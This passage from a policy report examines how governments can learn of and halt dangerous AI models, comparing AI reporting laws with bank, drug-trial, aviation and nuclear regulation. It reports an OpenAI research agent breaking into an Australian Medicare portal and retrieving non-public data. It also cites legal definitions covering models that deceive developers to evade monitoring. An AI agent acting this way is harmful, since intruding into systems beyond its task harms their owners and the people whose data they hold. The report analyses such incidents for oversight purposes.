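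Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). The government withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. The next developer to receive such an order still won't know whether it is lawful.

The case showed that a government power to stop a model can work when persuasion fails. Anthropic had refused a request to withdraw Fable 5, but it obeyed the order within hours. Officials also acted quickly, despite worries that they would be too slow, though they could do so partly because the law required so little of them.

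### The Pentagon's label

When the government sent the letter, it was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models, and contract talks with the Department of War had broken down. On 3 March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which let the department exclude its products from defence contracts. He issued the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions in court.

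A federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It permanently blocked the designation under one law, finding that it was invalid and that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the difference. The appeals court held that the statute before it covers a supplier whose product might fail the military, even if the supplier means no harm. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had cited its terms of use in objecting to a possible military operation. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's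 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported on 13 November that Anthropic had challenged the ruling. The designation remained a risk for defence contractors that use Anthropic's models.

The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the appeals court found that the designation it reviewed was made because the company refused a contract term. Neither court ruled on the June export order.

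Hegseth publicly celebrated that order, and the government sent no such letter to Anthropic's rivals. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, the Commerce Department lifted the controls in 18 days, and OpenAI also had to limit a release. The evidence does not show that the order was retaliation, though the process did not require officials to show that they would have treated another company the same way.

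A new law could require equal treatment, stated reasons and a chance to respond, but the appeals ruling suggests that these requirements may not be enough to protect developers from a hostile official. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the Department of War skipped steps that the statute required before it excluded a supplier, and the court called this a harmless error. Congress may also have to specify that an order issued without the required steps is void.

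## Who outside the company is told, and when

US officials could act against Fable 5 because they had heard about Amazon's discovery. Anyone outside a company who might delay or restrict a model first has to learn of a reason to do so. A developer can warn them that a model has or may have a dangerous ability (a threshold notice) or report that something has already gone wrong (an incident notice). A threshold notice can arrive before anyone is hurt, but most legal reporting duties with short deadlines concern incidents.

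The states also define incidents narrowly. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
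- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Only deception by the model can trigger a report before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition, which New York copied. The act's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition that also counts thefts causing property damage, so the legislature had broader wording available.

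### What the rules require

In both states, the results of threshold tests reach outsiders more slowly. A large developer does not have to publish a summary of its risk assessments until it releases the model. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company that finished such an assessment the day after sending its last summary could wait about three months to report it. By comparison, OpenAI rolled out Astra 27 days after first having doubts about it.

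The European Union requires an earlier but less specific notice. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once a general-purpose model meets the condition for systemic risk, or once the developer knows that it will. The Act presumes systemic risk based on the amount of compute used in training, so this notice can arrive before training ends. The Commission learns that a very large model exists or is coming, but not whether the model can help someone build a weapon. The developer can attach an argument that its model is an exception.

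Developers' own frameworks come closer to promising notice when a model crosses a threshold. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the company's ordinary level of protection. Google DeepMind aims to share information with appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a material risk to public safety that the company has not reduced. OpenAI's April 2025 framework provides for publishing test results with major releases but contains no comparable promise to governments. OpenAI nevertheless told the White House about its plan to delay Astra.

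| Rule | What the developer reports | To whom | By when | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | A model meets the systemic-risk condition, or will | European Commission | Two weeks at most | The Commission publishes a list of such models |
| EU Code of Practice | A Model Report on risks and safeguards | AI Office | Before the model goes on the market | Not automatically |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Everyone | At or before release | Yes, with redactions |
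| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Summaries of assessments of risk from internal use | A state office | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | That a model may be a covered frontier model | Federal agencies | Voluntary, no deadline | No |
| Anthropic's policy (version 2.2) | A model needs stronger protection | A US government body | No deadline | Not required |
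| Google DeepMind's framework | A critical level with an unreduced risk | Appropriate authorities | An aim, no deadline | Not required |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | No |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | A critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours | No |
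| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Not automatically |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office | 2 days | Not automatically |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | 5 days | Not automatically |

The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the wording of Article 55. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the code's two deadlines, one of which is two days for disruption that is "serious and irreversible". ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report, so a developer cannot wait for proof that its model was responsible. Latham & Watkins still thought the code left the criteria for reporting unclear.

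New York is also stricter than California about when the deadline period starts. The 72 hours begin when the company formally determines that an incident has occurred, or when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't delay the deadline by delaying the determination. No state has a similar rule for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

### What the recipient can do

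California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers. It may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, and from 2027 it must summarise them in an annual report that does not name the companies. SB 53 does not let the office order a developer to delay a model, restrict access or answer a follow-up question. If a company reports on time and has followed its own framework, the report gives no one power over the model under that law.

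New York's office has slightly more options. According to the text from the New York State Senate, it must consider sending reports to the Attorney General, and it can recommend changes to the law in its annual report, which starts in 2028. But it can't stop a model either. The authority that receives a 24-hour warning may be able to do more, because the police can use their ordinary powers against an immediate danger.

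Only the European Commission receives notices under a law that also lets it act against the model. A vague notice is less of a problem for the Commission because it can also request documents under Article 91 of that law, the EU AI Act.

Executive Order 14409 doesn't let federal agencies hold back a covered model they are told about under the order, but they can prepare for it. The order, as published in the Federal Register, creates a clearinghouse, run with the AI industry, to check software weaknesses and coordinate repairs. Officials could use it to protect hospitals or banks against what a new model can do.

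### The break-in at an Australian Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, eastern Australian time (used for all dates below), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and this internal version lacked a public model's usual safeguards. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on nearly 100 pages of government emails and messages, the agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

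OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first noticed it the following afternoon.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in, 19 June | OpenAI's internal record, 12 August | 54 days |
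| Internal record | Email to Services Australia, 10 September | 29 days |
| Email | Staff notice it, 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| Email | The agency takes the portal offline, 15 September | 5 days, 15 hours |
| Email | The Prime Minister's office hears of it, 19 September | 9 days |
| Email | The public hears of it, 24 September | 14 days |

The government therefore waited 83 days for the notice, and the public 97 days for the news. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long". The comparison with deadlines elsewhere depends on the date from which the delay is counted. Counting from 12 August, the latest date by which OpenAI could have recorded the break-in, the email would have missed every deadline.

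| Deadline | Would have expired | OpenAI's email came | Did the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, critical infrastructure (2 days) | 14 August | 27 days later | Probably not; officials called the impact low, and the portal was outside the EU |
| RAISE Act (72 hours) | 15 August | 26 days later | No; the act was not yet in force |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach (5 days) | 17 August | 24 days later | Doubtful, for the same reasons as above |
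| SB 53 (15 days) | 27 August | 14 days later | Apparently not; nobody died or was injured |

SB 53 would have been little use to Australia even if it had applied. The report would have gone to California's emergency office, and SB 53 does not let that office share it with foreign governments. OpenAI also seems not to have broken any Australian rule. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing the broadcaster ABC, reports that government sources thought a violation of Australian law unlikely.

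A stricter deadline could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email, but not the 54 days before that, when OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. A developer that rarely searches its logs will discover few incidents and so have few to report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission wants developers to keep continuous records before anything goes wrong, because early evidence is easily lost or overwritten. A duty to monitor would have helped Australia more than a 72-hour deadline alone.

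The government caused some of the delay. The portal stayed online for more than five days after OpenAI's email, partly because the agency had to confirm the weakness first. A named contact available at any hour would have saved up to a day and a half. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, said that incident reports should be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's report met none of these standards.

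Once Australian officials had the notice, they could repair their own website but had no evident power over OpenAI's agent. Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman and set up a taskforce. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to Australian AI inquiry days after Medicare breach*, a Senate inquiry sent Altman and Dario Amodei written requests to appear at a public hearing in Canberra on 1 October. The hearing date was 104 days after the break-in. The government also plans AI safety legislation for 2027, so the notice may eventually lead to a new power.

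### American testers first

Britain has an expert body of the kind Australia lacked, the AI Security Institute, which often sees models before the public does. But the institute has no legal right to that access. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

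Neither company had answered Kelly's questions when the article appeared on 25 September. Kelly reports that the institute would not get access to the models, which suggests that the companies complied, though neither had confirmed it. This was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. Both companies had launched the models on 22 September, two days before Politico's report, so if they did comply, British testers lost the chance to find faults before release.

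A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies", and described it as the policy for every new frontier model. A better argument is that if a model can find unknown weaknesses in widely used software, the US government may want to repair its own systems before more people learn what the model can do. But the wait for American tests could last indefinitely unless those tests have a deadline, and a British expert might notice something the Americans missed.

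The White House's request was not a legal order, and Executive Order 14409 does not forbid developers from sharing a model with an ally. But the order invites developers to choose their early partners together with the government, which gives officials a chance to object. The Commerce Department had cut off two of Anthropic's models three months earlier, so the company had good reason to take the request seriously.

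The episode suggests that a foreign government relying on goodwill will hear about a model when the developer and the developer's own government are ready. The EU is in a stronger position because its law imposes duties on companies that sell models in Europe. A company that signed the code must give the AI Office a report before its model goes on the European market, whatever the US government prefers. American officials could still insist on testing the model first, but the company would then have to delay its European launch or break its commitment.

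The United States and China have started to set up a way to warn each other about AI incidents. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for such warnings on 25 September 2026, along with a wider dialogue on AI whose next exchange was due by November, Axios reported. Neither government appears to have published a definition of an incident or a deadline for reporting one, or to have announced that it has used the channel. The channel also depends on each government first being told of incidents at home. The US government could not have warned anybody in July about the Medicare break-in, because OpenAI had not yet found it in its own logs.

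### Reasons to wait or keep quiet

Developers have three main objections to telling people sooner or more openly. One is that a report may expose trade secrets, such as how a company trains or tests its models. This is a reason to limit publication, which existing laws already do. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from public records requests. A company can also remove trade secrets from documents it must publish, but it has to describe and justify the removals as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years. A secret could still leak from a government office, and officials who receive only a short summary may not learn enough to act.

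The danger of helping attackers is more serious. California's legislature cited it as a reason for confidentiality, finding that publication could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. In Australia, an announcement on 10 September would have told criminals about a weakness in a government website that was still online. The agency removed that danger by taking the site down five days later, but the public wasn't told for another nine days. During that time, the agency's head of information security told the minister's office that he would try to get OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent.

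Officials may have needed some of that time to check whether the agent had entered other systems. But they also worried about looking unprepared, and a confidential notice lets a government protect its reputation as well as its computers. A fixed period of secrecy, which officials could extend only for a stated security reason, would protect the repairs without letting the people whom the news might embarrass decide when to publish it.

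False alarms are the strongest argument against reporting every suspicious event. If an automated search wrongly flags one agent run in a million, a review of a billion runs would produce 1,000 false alarms. At two hours each, one person would need about a year to check them. A small government office could not do this for several developers. It makes sense for the company to sort the alarms first and report those in which an agent seems to have entered someone else's system, even if the investigation is not finished.

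Such early reports will contain mistakes. In September, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the agent's visits to other government sites as apparently "entirely normal". According to a later timeline in Information Age, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those sites before it turned to Medicare. Both state laws allow a company to amend its first report, and the European Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. A company that expects a lawsuit after every report will probably wait for its lawyers before reporting.

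Too many false alarms are much less of a concern for threshold notices. A developer releases only a handful of major models a year, so an authority would receive only a few warnings. Officials might waste some time preparing if a company privately reported that it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, then withdrew the warning after more tests. But if the company said nothing and the model had crossed it, they might first find out on the day of release.

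## How industries with an outside stop power use it

A warning is more useful when the official who receives it can stop the activity. US regulators of banks, medicines, aircraft and nuclear power have had that authority for decades, and they have sometimes used it too late. Official inquiries tend to follow disasters, so these regulators' best-known failures show more about how a stop power goes wrong than about how often it does.

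| Power | Banking | Drug trials | Aviation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Regulators, within limits set by Congress | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA); the company or university running the trial may add stopping rules | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in each plant's licence |
| Making the determination | Follows from the bank's accounts, which examiners check | An FDA division director | For a new design, largely the manufacturer's employees acting for the FAA; for aircraft in service, the FAA | The plant's operators from day to day; the NRC in a dispute |
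| Choosing the consequence | Largely Congress, in advance | The FDA | The FAA | The licence for listed faults; the NRC for others |
| Checking | Bank examiners | FDA inspectors and, in some trials, a monitoring board | FAA staff | NRC inspectors based at the plant |
| Punishing failure | Regulators and courts | The FDA and courts | The FAA and courts | The NRC and courts |

Companies in these industries hold fewer of the five powers than AI developers do, but they produce most of the evidence that officials rely on.

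### Banks that run short of capital

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold all its assets and paid all its debts. Once losses use up the capital, further losses fall on depositors or, in the United States, on the fund that insures their deposits.

*Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. Regulators could choose freely among enforcement actions and preferred to work informally with the banks. The auditors thought regulators should have acted more strongly in 37 cases, and called for a "tripwire system" tied to specific unsafe practices. That December, Congress passed a law requiring "prompt corrective action", but it tied the compulsory steps to capital instead.

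The ratios below come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Capital measures and capital category definitions*, and most of the duties come from the U.S. Code. The first three ratios divide different measures of capital by the bank's risk-weighted assets, while the leverage ratio uses unweighted assets.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
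| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | No payouts to owners that would leave the bank undercapitalised (this applies to every bank) |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits gathered through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 6% | Under 4.5% | Under 4% | A plan to restore capital, generally within 45 days; limits on growth and new business |
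| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 4% | Under 3% | Under 3% | The regulator must take at least one further step, such as ordering a share sale or dismissing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | – | Tangible equity is 2% of total assets or less; the regulator must generally take over the bank within 90 days |

A bank must pass every capital test to count as well or adequately capitalised, so one with total capital of 9 per cent but a leverage ratio of 3.5 per cent is undercapitalised. The largest banks face an additional leverage test. Regulators can also treat a bank as one category lower for unsafe practices, after notice and a chance for a hearing, but they can't use this power to classify it as critically undercapitalised.

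The law allows exceptions to the 90-day deadline but makes them hard to use. The regulator must appoint either a receiver, who winds up the bank, or a conservator, who runs it. It can take another action only if it records in writing why that would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees. That decision expires after another 90 days unless the regulator renews it. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the bank meets several conditions, including positive net worth, and the heads of both agencies certify that they don't expect it to fail.

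The financial crisis that began in 2007 gave this system its first serious test. For GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), auditors followed 569 banks that became undercapitalised or worse between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period:

- 270 had failed, and every failure had cost the insurance fund money
- 223 were still undercapitalised or on the list of problem banks
- 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund
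- 30 were open and out of trouble

Another 25 banks failed without first falling into the lower categories. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of assets at failed banks that had gone through the process and 29.1 per cent at those that had not. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

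A bank's capital was a late warning of failure, because it falls only after the bank has recorded its losses. Regulators had often noticed trouble much earlier. Of 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed, 82.5 per cent had been on a watch list within two years of failing, and their median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Regulators could have acted during that time, but the law did not require them to. In many cases they took no enforcement action or waited until the last days.

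The rule has effects that a count of failures doesn't capture. Regulators told GAO that banks hold extra capital to stay above the thresholds, and that the deadline helps state officials close a bank despite pressure to keep it open. A review by inspectors general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) found that regulators had applied the rule appropriately, but that its reliance on capital limited its effect.

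Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without triggering the rule. According to the Federal Reserve, the bank had exceeded its required capital ratios from 2017 to 2022, and its ratios put it in the well-capitalised category. It had invested deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Accounting rules let it leave those losses out of its capital because it planned to hold most of these bonds until they matured.

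The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes how the bank collapsed in three days. On 8 March its parent announced that it had sold securities at a $1.8 billion loss and planned to raise capital. The next day customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, although the bank had only $15.5 billion of equity. On 10 March it could not meet requests for another $100 billion, and California's regulator closed it. The FDIC later estimated the insurance fund's loss at about $16.1 billion.

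The parent company had reported unrealised losses of about $15 billion on the bonds it planned to hold. Subtracting them from the bank's equity, and from its assets of about $209 billion, gives a very different ratio (ignoring tax):

- As reported: 15.5 / 209 ≈ 7.4 per cent
- With the bond losses: 0.5 / 194 ≈ 0.3 per cent

The second figure is far below the 2 per cent that defines a critically undercapitalised bank.

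Better triggers might not have been enough. Kupiec (2023) told the Senate that supervisors already had ample powers to correct serious problems and that this bank's risks were obvious. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023) partly supports him, reporting that Federal Reserve staff began preparing an enforcement action in August 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later.

In *Bank Supervision* (2024), GAO asked Congress to consider compulsory triggers based on warning signs other than low capital, such as poor management or risk concentrated in one kind of asset. In 2011, GAO had asked regulators to consider such triggers. Regulators later raised the capital ratios but did not add the triggers, and Congress had not acted by February 2026.

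An early trigger would also produce more false alarms. GAO built a model that predicted bank failure from capital, bad loans and other warning signs. For early 2008, the model gave banks that later failed without first triggering the rule an average 20 per cent chance of failing within a year, against 3 per cent for healthy banks. A 20 per cent chance is enough to justify sending in examiners or limiting growth, but hardly enough to close a bank automatically.

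AI regulators could copy banking law's deadline for action without its numerical trigger. If a developer could not rule out that its model had crossed a threshold, access restrictions could begin after a fixed number of days unless a named official recorded why another response would be safer and a second agency agreed. The numerical trigger is harder to copy because there is no agreed formula for scoring a simulated cyberattack, as there is for a bank's capital ratio. Even the capital ratio did not trigger action before Silicon Valley Bank failed.

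### Thirty days before a drug trial

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send the FDA its animal test results, manufacturing details and trial plan. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application*, the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. Under OpenAI's proposed federal law, a release could similarly go ahead if testers missed their deadline, but the testers could not block it even if they finished on time.

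The FDA objects to a drug trial by imposing a clinical hold, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one under way. A hold may cover all or part of the work. The FDA can impose a hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the application doesn't contain enough information to assess the risk. It can therefore stop a trial without proving that the drug is dangerous.

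This second ground would be very useful for AI. A developer that could not show what its model could do would have to run more tests before going ahead, instead of deciding for itself how much doubt to accept.

The FDA can impose a hold by telephone, but must briefly explain its reasons at once. According to FDA's *Manual of Policies and Procedures* (2018), only a division director or acting director can impose or lift a hold, and the agency must send a full written explanation within 30 days. Once the company submits a response that addresses all the problems identified, the agency has 30 days to answer. A 1997 law made that second deadline compulsory (Federal Register, 1998). An incomplete response does not start the 30-day period, but the company knows which problems it has to solve. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic about Fable 5 did not list the problems to solve.

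The FDA uses holds routinely. In a peer-reviewed 2016 study, FDA researchers Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser found that the agency had put roughly 9 per cent of one year's new applications on hold. The number of holds rose by 36 per cent between 2014 and early 2018, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018). Using the power this regularly gives officials more practice than using it once in an emergency would.

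The FDA's power to stop a clinical trial depends on the agency knowing what happens after the trial starts. In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA found that earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions severe enough that the trial's rules required the researchers to stop, and that the researchers had continued without promptly telling the agency. In January 2000, the FDA put all gene therapy trials at the university's institute on hold. The university and a children's hospital later paid just over $500,000 each to settle the government's claims, without admitting wrongdoing.

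The researchers had a threshold, a fixed consequence and an outside regulator with the power to stop the trial, but these did not protect Gelsinger because the regulator did not hear about the earlier reactions in time. A developer that told a government about its tests before release but not about alarms during internal use would leave a similar gap.

Many large trials also have a data monitoring board of independent specialists, who can see how patients in each group are doing while the company's trial staff cannot. The board recommends whether to continue the trial, and the sponsor, usually the drug company, decides. US rules require a board only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot give consent.

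Advice from a trial's safety board can end a drug's development, as it did with Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib. On 2 December 2006, the board reported that 82 patients taking the drug had died, against 51 in the comparison group, in a trial of about 15,000 people. Pfizer stopped the trial that day and abandoned the drug, although its chief executive had told investors two days earlier that torcetrapib was one of the most important compounds of its generation.

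Pfizer could legally have rejected the advice, but it would then have had to explain those deaths to the FDA. The FDA could have imposed a hold, and Pfizer needed its approval to sell the drug. METR and Apollo Research advise AI developers, but no regulator with similar powers backs their advice. Their evidence is also weaker, because a trial board compares deaths in two similar groups, while an AI evaluator often has to guess what a determined attacker could do with a model.

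### The 737 MAX

The FAA certifies new airliners but delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. Under Organization Designation Authorization, a company's employees approve tests and documents on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. Delegation saves the government from hiring an engineer for every part of every aircraft, and it uses the people who know the design best. The FAA can still ground aircraft in service.

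Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. One faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly, as happened on a Lion Air flight that crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault. In December, FAA staff estimated that without a repair the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

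China's aviation regulator was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, on 11 March 2019. The European Union, Britain, Australia and several others followed on the 12th. That day the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review had found no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded the aircraft on the morning of the 13th, and the FAA followed a few hours later, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two accidents. The agency did not let the MAX carry passengers again until November 2020.

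In September 2020, an inquiry by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure faulted both Boeing and the FAA. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know this when they agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Some of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew of safety concerns but did not pass them on. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of these employees said they had perceived potential undue pressure. An international panel of aviation regulators had concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it properly. Indonesian investigators also found that maintenance errors and several other factors contributed to the first crash.

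These findings are relevant to plans that apply aviation's approach to AI, such as Anthropic's draft rules. The Boeing employees had government authority, but their careers depended on Boeing. METR's staff at Anthropic depend less on the company but have no official authority. A law could give legal authority to examiners whom the company neither employs nor chooses.

The MAX case is weaker evidence against delegation itself. The FAA had delegated certification work for decades, during which airline travel became much safer. The agency also does not always wait for proof. In January 2013 it grounded Boeing's 787 after two battery failures that had killed nobody. With the MAX, it waited for data connecting the crashes, while China grounded the plane because a new model had crashed twice in similar ways within five months. China's approach would ground some safe aircraft, but regulators can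 lift a grounding once they have the data.

### Davis-Besse

A US nuclear plant can operate only with a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the licence lists faults that require a shutdown. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, if operators found a leak through the metal boundary that contains the reactor's cooling water, they had six hours under the licence to take the reactor out of normal operation and another 30 to cool it down. They did not have to wait for an order. Resident inspectors, NRC employees who work at the plant every day, checked that operators followed the licence.

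The rule worked only after somebody established that there was a leak. In early 2001, engineers at another plant found cracks in the metal tubes through which control rods enter the reactor. In August, the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their tubes by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for 30 March 2002. NRC staff had good reason to suspect a leak and drafted an order to shut the plant by 31 December. FirstEnergy objected, and the NRC accepted 16 February instead, 47 days after its original deadline.

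In March, after the plant had shut down, workers found a hole about the size of a football in the top of the reactor vessel. Acid in the leaking water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure, still kept the cooling water in. The NRC later estimated that the lining could have failed after another two to 13 months of operation.

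The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the agency had made the decision largely to limit FirstEnergy's financial losses. He also found that it appeared to have set "an unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof of a safety problem", although the legal standard was reasonable assurance that the public was safe. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the criticism and defended his staff's judgement. In 2004, GAO found that the NRC had no specific guidance on when to order a shutdown, and that its estimate of the risk was flawed.

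Some of this is hindsight, because NRC staff were worried about cracked tubes and did not know about the hole. FirstEnergy had also misled them. In 2006 it admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the agency, and it agreed to pay $28 million. But the resident inspectors had known about acid deposits on the reactor two years earlier without recognising what the deposits meant. Being at the plant every day gave them access to the evidence, but they needed a specialist to interpret it.

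Officials with the power to stop AI models could easily repeat the NRC's mistake. A company can calculate precisely how much it would lose in sales from a six-week delay, while its evaluators may only be able to say that they can't rule out a dangerous ability. Unless the law makes this doubt sufficient grounds for a temporary stop, officials will feel pressure to demand proof of danger or to settle on a date halfway between the ones the two sides want.

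### How the four compare with AI

| | Banking | Drug trials | Aviation | Nuclear power | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials measure the trigger? | Precisely, but capital falls late | Partly; deaths and side effects are countable, risk before a first trial is not | Partly; design tests are detailed, but crashes may be the first clear sign | Well for listed faults that operators can see | Poorly; results depend on how testers prompt and equip the model |
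| How much discretion is there? | Little at the lowest capital level, much before it | Considerable, within written grounds | Considerable | Little for listed faults, much for suspected ones | Developers decide in most cases; the European Commission has wide discretion |
| How fast can a stop come? | Within 90 days of the lowest category; Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in two | At once, or within the 30-day wait | At once; the MAX grounding came three days after the second crash | Hours for a confirmed leak; months at Davis-Besse | Hours for Fable 5; 25 days from OpenAI's first doubt to its Critical finding |
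| Who does the work? | Permanent examiners, though too few at Silicon Valley Bank | FDA reviewers and volunteer specialists | Mostly the manufacturer's staff | Usually at least two resident inspectors per plant, with specialists elsewhere | A few small teams of evaluators, mostly present by invitation |
| Can the company appeal? | A hearing before a downgrade for unsafe practices; dismissed managers can seek reinstatement | Reconsideration and dispute resolution inside the FDA | A federal appeals court | A hearing before an NRC licensing board | None in Executive Order 14409; ordinary lawsuits against other orders |

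Staffing is the easiest gap to close. The United States has more than 50 nuclear plant sites, so two resident inspectors at each comes to more than 100 people. The same ratio for five frontier AI developers would require ten. Each developer would probably need a larger team because its models change much faster than a reactor, but the government already pays for inspection on a larger scale at nuclear plants.

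The comparison fails most seriously because a stop can achieve less in AI, where rival models and copied weights can undo much of the benefit. When the FAA grounds an airliner, nobody can copy the aircraft and fly it elsewhere. When regulators close a bank, the FDIC protects insured depositors, and the closure doesn't give rivals the ability to make the same bad loans.

AI regulators would also have much less experience to draw on. GAO could test its warning signs against hundreds of bank failures, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes to check test scores against, and waiting for one to accumulate would defeat the purpose of having thresholds.

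Drug trials are the nearest match for internal deployment, because the FDA's authority begins before anyone takes the drug, long before it goes on sale. But trial volunteers agree to the risk, and a bad reaction usually harms only the person who took the drug. An escaped AI agent might harm people who never agreed to the risk, such as the patients of a hospital or the customers of a bank whose systems it enters. That is a reason for an AI regulator to require more evidence before internal use than the FDA requires before a small trial.

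## What happens in industries that police themselves

Even regulators who can close a bank or a reactor leave most of the daily work to the companies, so it matters how well companies keep their own rules. Researchers have compared what companies promised with what they did in several industries. In most of the schemes they studied, companies answered to a shared standard, whereas each AI developer writes its own framework.

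### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. The 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most of the public didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little on its own to improve its reputation.

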